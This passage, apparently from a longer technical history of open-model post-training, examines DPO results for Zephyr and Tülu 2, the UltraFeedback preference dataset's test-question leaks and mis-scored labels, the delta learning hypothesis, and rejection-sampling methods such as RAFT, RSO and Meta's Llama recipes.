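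Tunstall and colleagues mainly tested Zephyr on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a model's answers to questions and follow-ups in eight areas from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 7.34, while Llama 2 Chat 70B, Meta's RLHF model with ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86. That comparison made Zephyr famous, but Zephyr trailed Llama 2 Chat on AlpacaEval, where it won 90.6% of its comparisons to Llama's 92.7%, and on MMLU, where it was eight points behind. It was also much weaker than the commercial models at math and coding. The researchers had optimized for helpfulness alone and left safety to future work.

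To measure how much DPO had contributed, they trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass through the data at each stage. The AlpacaEval column includes the standard error.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 ± 1.63 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 ± 1.23 |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.54 ± 1.44 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 ± 1.22 |

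Without SFT, DPO failed badly. The model had never learned the format of a conversation, so it would answer a question and then keep printing the markers that separate speakers. DPO after SFT raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36. The AlpacaEval score rose by 0.42 points, which is less than the error on either model's score and could easily be chance. Tunstall and colleagues call this a large improvement on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval result does not support that. The final Zephyr, after three passes of DPO, clearly leads the SFT model on AlpacaEval, by about five points.

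In the third row, the second stage trained the model to imitate the same top-rated answers that DPO treated as chosen, and both scores dropped. DPO's benefit therefore seems to have come from the contrast between good and bad answers.

The model also overfitted after a single pass of DPO. It could tell chosen from rejected answers in the training data almost perfectly, which usually means that a model is memorizing and should stop training. Yet further passes didn't hurt its scores, and the team released the version trained for three. Lambert, a co-author, later cautioned that the score differences between numbers of passes were probably within MT-Bench's noise. He added that research labs commonly pick the highest score quickly.

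### Tülu 2

Zephyr was a single small model, and the 2023 debate over DPO was largely about whether the method would scale. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) answered this within weeks in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on a new mixture of about 326,000 examples, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings. The largest model took about seven days on a 512-core cluster of Google's TPU chips.

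The team had not expected Zephyr's settings to work for a model ten times the size, but training was stable. According to Lambert, it was the team's first 70B run to converge and perform strongly, and the only time in his career that a first run had worked. The base model, SFT data and training code all differed from Zephyr's, so this was a real test of the recipe, though not a fully independent one, because Lambert is an author of both papers and both thank DPO's inventors for advice.

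The table gives each model's scores before and after DPO. The last column averages seven tests, including AlpacaEval but not MT-Bench.

| Size | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | TyDiQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

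DPO raised AlpacaEval win rates substantially at every size, and the 70B model had the best MT-Bench score of any open model at the time. But the 7B model's MT-Bench score didn't change, and the 70B model's overall average fell. Most of that decline came from the multilingual benchmark TyDiQA, where the score fell by a third. Ivison and colleagues suspect this was because the data was mostly English and they had made no effort to include other languages. DPO also made the 70B model's answers 40% longer.

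Ivison and colleagues concluded that DPO improves open-ended answers without damaging the model's other abilities. This is roughly right, except for multilingual ability. After DPO, the 70B model's conversational answers scored higher with GPT-4 as the judge, while its scores on knowledge, math, reasoning and coding changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction.

### Copying the recipe

Anyone who wanted to repeat this could do so almost at once. Hugging Face played a large part in that because it owned both the recipe and the software. Its TRL library was originally built around PPO. The release notes, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, announced a ready-made DPO program contributed by Kashif Rasul, also an author of the Zephyr paper. Users supply a model and a list of prompts with chosen and rejected answers, and the program handles the training.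 Adding DPO by hand to existing training code is not much harder, since the loss takes four to six lines by Lambert's estimate.

On November 10, 2023, Hugging Face released all the code for replicating Zephyr. Its *Alignment Handbook* pairs general training scripts with a settings file for each run, so anyone who copies the recipe also copies the learning rate, β and the number of passes. This mattered because the method's settings had confused people for months. The scripts can train all of a model's weights or, if memory is short, only a small set of added ones, as in the 74% run described earlier.

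The handbook also influenced what people tried. Its first release was to cover SFT, reward modeling, rejection sampling and DPO, but not PPO. The handbook called DPO "a powerful and promising alternative to PPO". TRL's documentation has a similar effect on the choice of data. Its short opening example still trains a small model on UltraFeedback, so a newcomer who follows it starts with both DPO and a dataset from 2023.

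By May 2025, the handbook's code had 5,172 stars and 442 copies on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. This is weak evidence of adoption, because people can star a project without using it to train a model. Other companies' software provides stronger evidence. The chip maker Cerebras lists a settings file named after Zephyr in its customer guide, *Language Models*. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* explains how to start a DPO run with a single command. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, a post on the library's design, describes PPO's collection of models as an arrangement that looked canonical until DPO and related methods eliminated much of it.

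### Algorithm, data, base model or judge?

DPO's reputation rests on a few models that combined it with other new things, so it is hard to say how much DPO contributed to their success.

Much of Zephyr's headline result came from its base model, Mistral 7B. Mistral's own instruction-tuned version scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, level with Llama 2 Chat 70B. Tülu 2's 7B model went through the same preference stage as Zephyr but started from Llama 2, and it scored 6.27, over a point below Zephyr. The two models also had different SFT data, so the base model may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is three times as large as the gain from DPO in Zephyr's ablation. But DPO also added 8 to 11 points on AlpacaEval to Llama 2 models of every size, and a strong base can't explain those gains.

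How much the data mattered is harder to judge. The reference code from June used human preferences from HH-RLHF and votes from online forums, and DPO took off only once people ran it on UltraFeedback. Lambert suspected at the time that something about UltraFeedback "nudges DPO along", and in *Lecture 6* he ranks the base model and the data far above the choice of algorithm. But UltraFeedback can't have been essential. *Fine-tune Mistral-7b with Direct Preference Optimization*, a tutorial, points to Intel's neural-chat-7b-v3-1, which led the 7B models on Hugging Face's leaderboard when it came out. Intel had used only 12,900 pairs, in which the chosen answers came from OpenAI's models and the rejected ones from a 13B Llama 2 chatbot. Both datasets relied on OpenAI's models for their standard of quality, so AI feedback may have mattered more than UltraFeedback itself. The obvious test would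 have been to run DPO on the same model with a different preference dataset, but neither the Zephyr team nor the Tülu 2 team did this.

GPT-4's role as judge is a more serious problem. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and also scored MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so a model that learned its preferences from UltraFeedback would do well on both benchmarks whether or not people liked the model better. Lambert himself called this "a hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 favors models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong. Tülu 2's results fit this worry well. At 70B, both scores assigned by GPT-4 rose, while none of the other six tests improved by more than half a point.

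DPO probably made both Zephyr and Tülu 2 more pleasant to talk to, but the benchmarks probably exaggerated by how much. In the original DPO experiments, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. But the DPO model in those experiments had learned from human preferences, so GPT-4 was not judging a model trained on its own preferences. Neither the Zephyr paper nor the Tülu 2 paper includes human ratings.

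DPO's simplicity helps explain why it became the default once it worked, but not the timing, since it was just as simple in June as in October. A capable team could get equally good scores from PPO. Another group, Xwin-LM, used PPO with AI feedback that same autumn, and its 70B model won 95.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons, slightly more than Tülu 2's 95.1%. But Lambert noted that people were criticizing Xwin-LM for sharing few details. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a public PPO model that others had trained on HH-RLHF, and found no prompt or sampling setting with which it beat a base model. Groups choosing a method at the end of 2023 could either work PPO out largely for themselves or download a DPO recipe that ran in an afternoon.

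Many developers kept choosing DPO long after that. Lambert lists Ai2's Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, both from 2025, among the models that still used it after SFT. He now thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to use a method that could produce a better one.

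## Why did so many open models train on one preference dataset?

Teams that copied Zephyr or Tülu 2 generally took their preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The dataset, released in October 2023, covered a wider range of requests than earlier preference data, and Hugging Face soon published a version ready for DPO. UltraFeedback also contained the questions from a popular benchmark and about 2,000 wrong scores. People found both problems within months, but correcting the scores hardly changed the results.

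### Grading by GPT-4

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) set out to collect preferences for general conversation without human annotators. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, 21,000 from FLAN's academic tasks, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, a collection of prompts that a language model had rewritten to be harder. The rest came from FalseQA, whose questions contain false premises, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions likely to elicit common misconceptions.

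For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca and Pythia, and deliberately included several sizes of the same model. If the best answers had all come from ChatGPT, a model trained on the data could have learned to prefer ChatGPT's style. Meta's 7B, 13B and 70B chatbots write in much the same style but at different levels of quality, so style is a less useful guide to which answer is better.

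GPT-4 then read all four answers to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written standards for every score. Separately, it read one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. Four answers per prompt make six pairs, or about 384,000 for the whole dataset. Cui and colleagues counted 340,025, presumably because the other pairs were ties.

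To check GPT-4's grading, three students judged 400 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and three test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (55% to 58%). Random guessing would have produced 33% agreement, since ties were allowed. By this measure GPT-4 judged as well as another student would, but the students often disagreed.

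### From four answers to one pair

Before DPO can use the grades, someone has to reduce them to a single verdict. Take the moon-landing prompt again, with four possible answers and invented scores:

| Answer | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: People built a special rocket | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 9 |
| B: The Apollo program culminated in a landing | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 | 7 |
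| C: Astronauts met the people who live there | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| D: A list of more prompts for children | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.50 | 1 |

Hugging Face's "binarized" version would keep A as the chosen answer and pick B, C or D at random as the rejected one. Pairing A with B trains the model to use simpler words, pairing it with C trains the model not to make things up, and pairing it with D trains the model to answer the question. The finished pair doesn't record which of these was the problem, or how far ahead A was. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses this version in its experiments, reports 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. That is less than a fifth of the pairs available in the original.

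### What else was available

Developers who wanted preference data had several other options, though two of the four below came out after UltraFeedback.

| Dataset | Released | Size | Source of answers | Who judged them | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 162,000 pairs | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | MIT |
| Stanford SHP | Early 2023 | 198,556 pairs after filtering | Reddit comments | Reddit users, by voting | No standard license |
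| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 340,025 pairs | 17 models | GPT-4 | MIT |
| Nectar | November 2023 | About 183,000 prompts, seven answers each | Several models | GPT-4 | Apache 2.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | June 2024 | 10,681 prompts | Language models | Paid annotators | CC-BY-4.0 |

UltraFeedback suited chatbots better than older preference datasets did. Its answers averaged 305 tokens, compared with 95 for HH-RLHF's helpful answers, and the longer length was closer to what people expected from an assistant by late 2023. SHP recorded which comments forum users liked, and those comments were not written as an assistant's replies. UltraFeedback was also early, since Nectar and the first HelpSteer arrived only after Zephyr had made it part of a working recipe. Later work often followed that recipe. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a typical example, cites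 Zephyr's setup as its reason for using the binarized version. Size alone doesn't explain UltraFeedback's success. Cui and colleagues called it at least twice as large as other preference datasets, but their comparison left out SHP, and Nectar soon offered many more possible pairs.

AI labels were also far cheaper than human ones. At AlpacaFarm's rates, judging each of UltraFeedback's pairs once would cost about $102,000 with people and $2,000 with models. The actual GPT-4 bill was probably higher than $2,000 because GPT-4 also wrote explanations and critiques. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) estimates that labeling Tülu 3's preference data with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or less than four cents for each of the 271,000 prompts.

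UltraFeedback's MIT license allows commercial use, but the license could not remove OpenAI's restrictions on training with GPT-4's output. NVIDIA used human annotators for HelpSteer2 partly to avoid such restrictions.

### Leaked test questions and wrong scores

Cui and colleagues deliberately included the TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback because they wanted prompts that would test truthfulness, and the benchmark came with reference answers that GPT-4 could check responses against. They searched for overlap with only three other test sets, removed 48 prompts and advised users to check for overlap with their own tests. Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models included TruthfulQA, so anyone who used UltraFeedback was training on questions that helped determine a model's rank.

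Researchers at Ai2 pointed out in late 2023 that the dataset overlapped with TruthfulQA. Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, then warned that the TruthfulQA scores of Zephyr and of its own model, Notus, were probably inaccurate. Both organizations released cleaned versions of the dataset, but models trained on the old one were already in circulation. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo asked another developer whether its model had inherited the overlap and whether a second version would use clean data.

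It is unclear how much the overlap raised scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports training the Tülu 2 SFT model on different parts of UltraFeedback. Training on only the 811 TruthfulQA prompts lowered its truthfulness score from 56.6 to 55.7, while training on the FLAN prompts raised it to 62.4. So the model could improve on this test without having seen the questions. But training on 811 pairs is a very short run, and the questions might have more effect in a longer one.

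Such leaks were common in open data. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists a coding dataset that overlapped with the HumanEval test and a math dataset that overlapped with MATH. Researchers find such overlaps by searching for sequences of eight words or tokens that appear in both a training prompt and a test prompt. *Tulu 3* (2024) dropped any training set that overlapped with the tests reserved for the final evaluation. It also dropped sets that overlapped with tests used during development, but if dropping a set hurt the model significantly, it removed only the matching examples. *SmolTulu* (2024) still found an overlap of 0.61% between TruthfulQA and the resulting preference data.

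Argilla also discovered the wrong scores when its staff sorted the chosen answers by score and noticed bad ones at the top. GPT-4's critiques of these answers were harsh, yet the recorded overall score was usually 10. The staff narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 cases. In the moon-landing example, the same error would turn D's 1 into a 10, and DPO would train the model to prefer a list of prompts to an actual answer.

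The Zephyr paper describes choosing answers by their average rating, but according to Argilla, the data used for Zephyr followed the overall score, which is why the error mattered. When Argilla selected the answers again using the average of the four ratings, the chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts, far more than the 3% affected by the known error. Most of these changes, then, probably occurred because the two grading methods disagreed about answers of similar quality.

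Argilla trained Notus on the new pairs, starting from Zephyr's SFT model and using the same recipe. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr, and won 91.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 90.6%. Argilla presented Notus as an improvement, but the AlpacaEval results in the Zephyr paper had standard errors of more than one point. Replacing half of the preferred answers made almost no measurable difference to these scores.

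The single chosen-rejected label also hides a choice about values, since UltraFeedback's four ratings don't include safety. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, reports rescoring 500 random pairs. Two general reward models agreed with the labels 73% and 75% of the time, but a scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45% of the time, slightly below chance. Many of the prompts have little to do with safety, so the result is better evidence that the labels don't reflect safety than that they favor harmful answers.

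### The delta learning hypothesis

The Notus result is easier to understand if a model learns mainly from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis. They propose that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected answer in some informative way.

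They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, wrote 5.9 on average. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4, as expected from imitation. They then used DPO to train the same model to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It began writing 81 headings per answer, turning almost every word into a heading, even though all the training examples had fewer headings than it normally wrote. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1.

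A second experiment used real differences in quality. The team removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on what remained. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

The main experiment tested whether the expensive part of the Tülu 3 recipe was necessary. Ai2 had collected answers from strong models, some with around 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8B SFT model but replaced the answers. A small model wrote every chosen answer, the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one, and no person or model scored them. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

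| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3's original data | Several models, mostly stronger | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |

The best of the low-compute datasets matched the original, although the model that wrote its chosen answers was barely better than the model being trained. Generating the answers took about 6% of the computation used for the original. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than training on labels that always favored the larger model's answer.

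Geng and colleagues also prove a simplified version of the idea for models that sort inputs into two classes. Such a model can be represented as an arrow, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that arrow and the ideal one, θ*. Call the chosen and rejected teachers θ_c and θ_r, each with length 1. Preference training pushes the student toward the first and away from the second, along θ_c − θ_r. The part of that push that points toward the ideal is

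(θ_c − θ_r) · θ* = cos(θ_c, θ*) − cos(θ_r, θ*)

This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one. If the teachers' cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, the push toward the ideal is 0.2, even for a student that is already better than both at 0.6. The push also contains the teachers' errors, which could add to the student's own. But with many dimensions, the two sets of errors rarely point the same way, so the student usually improves if training stops early enough.

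The hypothesis has limits. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Two datasets made the student model worse. Both used the 72B model's answers as chosen and a 32B or 14B model's answers as rejected. The team suspects that training against rejected answers that are much better than the student's own suppresses good behavior. The quality of the chosen answers mattered too, but mainly when they were much worse than the student's. That may explain the small gain from the 1.5B model's answers.

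Two well-known 2025 recipes used pairs of this kind. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones for Ai2's Olmo 3 and for the reasoning data of Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Both teams chose the preferred answer by model size instead of using a judge, but neither relied on weak chosen answers. The recipes are also not two clear cases of outside adoption, because several of Geng's co-authors work at Ai2, and SmolLM3 came out in the same month as the delta learning paper, so its developers may have arrived at the method separately.

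### A rival explanation

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and used a reward model to sort the answers to each prompt into five quality levels. They measured the results mainly with a newer version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. When the chosen answer was always the best one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 regardless of the quality of the rejected answer. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the chosen answer raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

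Raising the quality of the chosen answers usually also widens the gap between them and the rejected ones, so the team tested the two effects separately. With the gap held roughly constant, improving the chosen answers added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers fixed added only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

Pan and colleagues also derived what DPO would produce if training reached its exact optimum. Let p_c(y) be the share of answer y among the chosen answers to a prompt, and p_r(y) its share among the rejected ones, with the two drawn independently. The ideal model is then proportional to

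π₀(y | x) · ( p_c(y) / p_r(y) )^(1/β)

They argue from this that DPO can't be expected to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. This holds when β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, because the formula then reduces to p_c. But the usual β of 0.1 raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose a trait appears in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones. Before rescaling, the formula multiplies the probability of answers with the trait by about 58 and that of answers without it by about 0.02. The ideal model would therefore show the trait far more often than the chosen answers do. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the 81 headings are consistent with the direction the formula predicts.

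The two sets of experiments are probably compatible. Many UltraFeedback answers came from 2023 models weaker than the Tülu 3 SFT model, and Geng and colleagues also found that better chosen answers helped in that range. Even the smaller gaps between chosen and rejected answers in Pan's experiments may have been wide enough that widening them further added little. The teams measured quality on different scales, so we can't confirm this from their results. On this evidence, the safest approach for a developer is to use chosen answers that are not much worse than the model's own and are clearly better than the rejected ones. Paying for stronger answers than that may bring little benefit.

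### Comparing whole datasets

Most teams choose among finished datasets, which differ in prompts, answers and labels all at once. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five of them on eight models with the same training settings and tests. They then combined the best pairs from all five into a new mixture, UltraMix. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks for two of the models, both first trained with Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning.

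| Preference data | Approximate size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 mix | 273,000 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mix | 44,000 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 pairs | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

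UltraFeedback ranked in the middle for both models. The comparison doesn't control for dataset size, which may explain some of the lead of the Tülu 3 mix, which is partly made from UltraFeedback. But size can't explain why UltraMix did better than the Tülu 3 mix with 30% fewer pairs.

To find which properties made the difference, Djuhera and colleagues had one language model rate the clarity of each prompt and sort it by task, and a separate reward model score both answers. In four of the five datasets, the reward model preferred the rejected answer in 20% to 30% of pairs. Their first filter kept clear prompts whose chosen answers scored high and beat the rejected ones. This left 170,000 pairs, on which Llama averaged 54.2, hardly better than with the Tülu 3 mix. Adding 17,000 math and coding pairs raised the average to 55.4, and another 3,000 pairs about information-seeking and reasoning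 raised it to 56.0. The mix of tasks therefore mattered at least as much as the cleaning. The breakdown of UltraFeedback in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also suggests that prompts matter. Changing the source of the prompts moved the average score by about two points, while using answers from weak, middling or strong models changed it by less than one.

On HelpSteer3, a newer NVIDIA dataset, keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps lowered Llama's average by 1.1 points, while keeping every pair in which the reward model agreed with the label raised it by 0.7. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that wider gaps stop helping after a certain point.

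The audit is itself partly circular, because the reward model that checked the labels was trained partly on UltraFeedback. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, which makes this less worrying. Llama's largest gain from using UltraMix instead of the Tülu 3 mix was on TruthfulQA, where it scored 63.3 rather than 56.8. The leaked questions are an obvious possible cause, though Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming problems, also raised the SFT model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.2, more than UltraFeedback did.

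## How did rejection sampling and open reward models spread?

The DPO recipes of late 2023 trained on a fixed collection of answers, most of them written by other models. Several large companies used a more laborious method called rejection sampling. They had their own model write many answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best one, and fine-tuned it on the chosen answers. Meta described the method in its reports on Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3.1 in 2024, and other companies published similar recipes, but most open groups left it out. Rejection sampling depends on a reliable reward model, and for most of 2023 the public ones were poor.

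### Choosing the best of n

If one in five of a model's answers to the moon-landing prompt suits a six-year-old, the chance that ten answers are all bad is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so ten samples include at least one good answer about 89% of the time. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model scores all n answers and the user sees only the top one. The model's weights stay the same, but each reply takes n times as much compute to generate.

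Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves that computation into training. The developer samples n answers to each training prompt, scores them and keeps the best. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these answers then makes the model more likely to answer that way on its first attempt. The developer can repeat the cycle with the improved model.

The 89% figure assumes a perfect judge. A judge that chose at random would pick a good answer only 20% of the time, the same as taking a single sample. If a judge approved every good answer and a fifth of the bad ones, 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.16) = 56% of the answers it approved would be good.

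Selection can move a model only so far. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of n multiplies an answer's probability by n·u^(n−1), which makes the top answers up to n times as likely and the poor ones very rare. The average logarithm of that factor is the KL divergence from the original model, the same quantity that InstructGPT's penalty limits:

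KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. Ties and repeated answers reduce the shift, so the formula gives a maximum. For n = 64 the maximum is 3.17 nats, so four times as many samples add only 1.34 nats. A single round with a modest n therefore can't move the model very far toward answers the reward model wrongly favors, whereas PPO can keep moving it for as long as training lasts. Repeating the cycle weakens this limit, because each round starts from the model the last one produced.

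### From selection to training

OpenAI had good results with best-of-n before it built InstructGPT. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They fine-tuned it on human demonstrations and trained a reward model on human comparisons. They then used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, which people preferred to the fine-tuned model's single answer 68% of the time. They also used it to train the fine-tuned model further with PPO, and people preferred the resulting model's answer to the fine-tuned model's 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-n was hardly better than best-of-n alone.

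Nakano and colleagues suggested several explanations. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites, and the reward model could compare what it had found. Selection also avoided the careful tuning that PPO needed. PPO made the model's answers less varied, so there was less to gain from selecting among them. The researchers called the method rejection sampling, but they did not train on the selected answers.

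Dong, Xiong and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Illinois, published *RAFT* in April 2023, three months before Llama 2. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the preferred answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained a smaller reward model on the same data. In each round, the model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the team fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. With 32 answers per prompt, the score stopped rising after 10 to 12 rounds.

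RAFT raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for the team's main PPO model. Those scores came from the reward model both methods had trained against, so the human comparisons are more informative. On 100 prompts, evaluators preferred RAFT's answer to that PPO model's 66 times and the PPO model's 14 times, with 20 ties. RAFT led another PPO model, which had a weaker KL penalty, by only 44 to 32.

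RAFT appealed to small laboratories mainly because it needed less memory than PPO. It samples, scores and fine-tunes in separate steps, so only one model has to be loaded at a time, compared with four for PPO. On the team's eight GPUs, PPO ran out of memory with a 7B reward model. Even with a 3B reward model, the team could train only a small set of added weights with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model. This difference probably favored RAFT in the comparison, but it also reflected what a university could realistically run. RAFT took about seven hours, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours.

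AlpacaFarm tested essentially the same method under the name expert iteration and found that it barely improved on SFT and fell well short of PPO. An open group reading both papers in mid-2023 could reasonably have concluded that rejection sampling was easier than PPO, but not that it was reliably as good.

### Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used rejection sampling on a much larger scale. Annotators compared pairs of answers every week until Meta had about 1.4 million comparisons. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used them to produce five successive versions of the chatbot. The first four used only rejection sampling. For the fifth, Meta also ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model.

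The report compares the two methods on breadth and depth. Rejection sampling generates many answers to each prompt, all from the same version of the model. PPO, as Meta ran it, generates one answer per prompt but updates the model after each batch, so later answers come from a slightly better model. Repeating rejection sampling makes the two methods more alike.

Repeated rounds of training also caused forgetting. Meta at first trained each version only on answers from the previous one, and the third version was worse at writing rhymes than earlier versions. Meta then began mixing in the best answers from all earlier versions. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

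Meta used only the 70-billion-parameter model to generate candidate answers. It then fine-tuned the smaller chatbots on the selected answers, so for them rejection sampling was also a form of distillation.

Human feedback was probably the hardest part to copy. As the chatbot improved, its answers became less like those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly. Meta therefore collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round. Lambert estimated in Interconnects in 2024 that Meta had probably spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data.

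Meta used public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, to start training its reward models before it had collected enough comparisons of its own. It kept the public data in the final training mixture because it did no apparent harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit.

### Rejection sampling in the statistician's sense

Statisticians had long used the term "rejection sampling" for a different procedure, which draws from a distribution that is hard to sample directly by drawing from an easier one and discarding some of the results at random. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, applied it to the ideal RLHF model from the DPO derivation, which is the SFT model with its answers reweighted by exp(r/β). The team, at Google, called its method RSO. It draws answers from the SFT model and accepts each with probability

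exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β )

where r_max is the highest score among the answers not yet accepted. With β at 0.5, the value the team used, an answer half a point below the best has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one a full point below has a 14% chance. The rule uses only a difference in scores, so the partition function Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. As β approaches zero, only the top answer survives, which is the best-of-n selection that Meta used. Liu and colleagues argue that this special case trusts the reward model too much.

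For each prompt, they cut 64 sampled answers to eight, paired them, had the reward model label each pair, and trained on the pairs with DPO's loss. The table shows how often a Google language model preferred the output of each trained 770-million-parameter model to the reference text.

| Method | Training data | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Best sampled answer only | 53.8% | 25.0% |
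| DPO | Existing human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO loss | Pairs of the SFT model's own answers | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| RSO | Pairs that passed statistical rejection | 71.9% | 41.0% |

On dialogue, most of the gain came from replacing old comparisons with the model's own answers, and the statistical filter added only 1.4 points. Human raters saw more benefit from the filter. Choosing among the last three models in the table, they picked RSO's summaries 48% of the time and its dialogue answers 31%, more often than either alternative. RAFT's low scores are weaker evidence against it than they look, because the team appears to have run it for only one round.

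### Six rounds for Llama 3.1

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a simpler loop, which Meta ran six times to produce Llama 3.1. In each round, annotators first compared answers from two different models and recorded how strongly they preferred the better one, which they could also edit to improve. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, except those between answers of similar quality.

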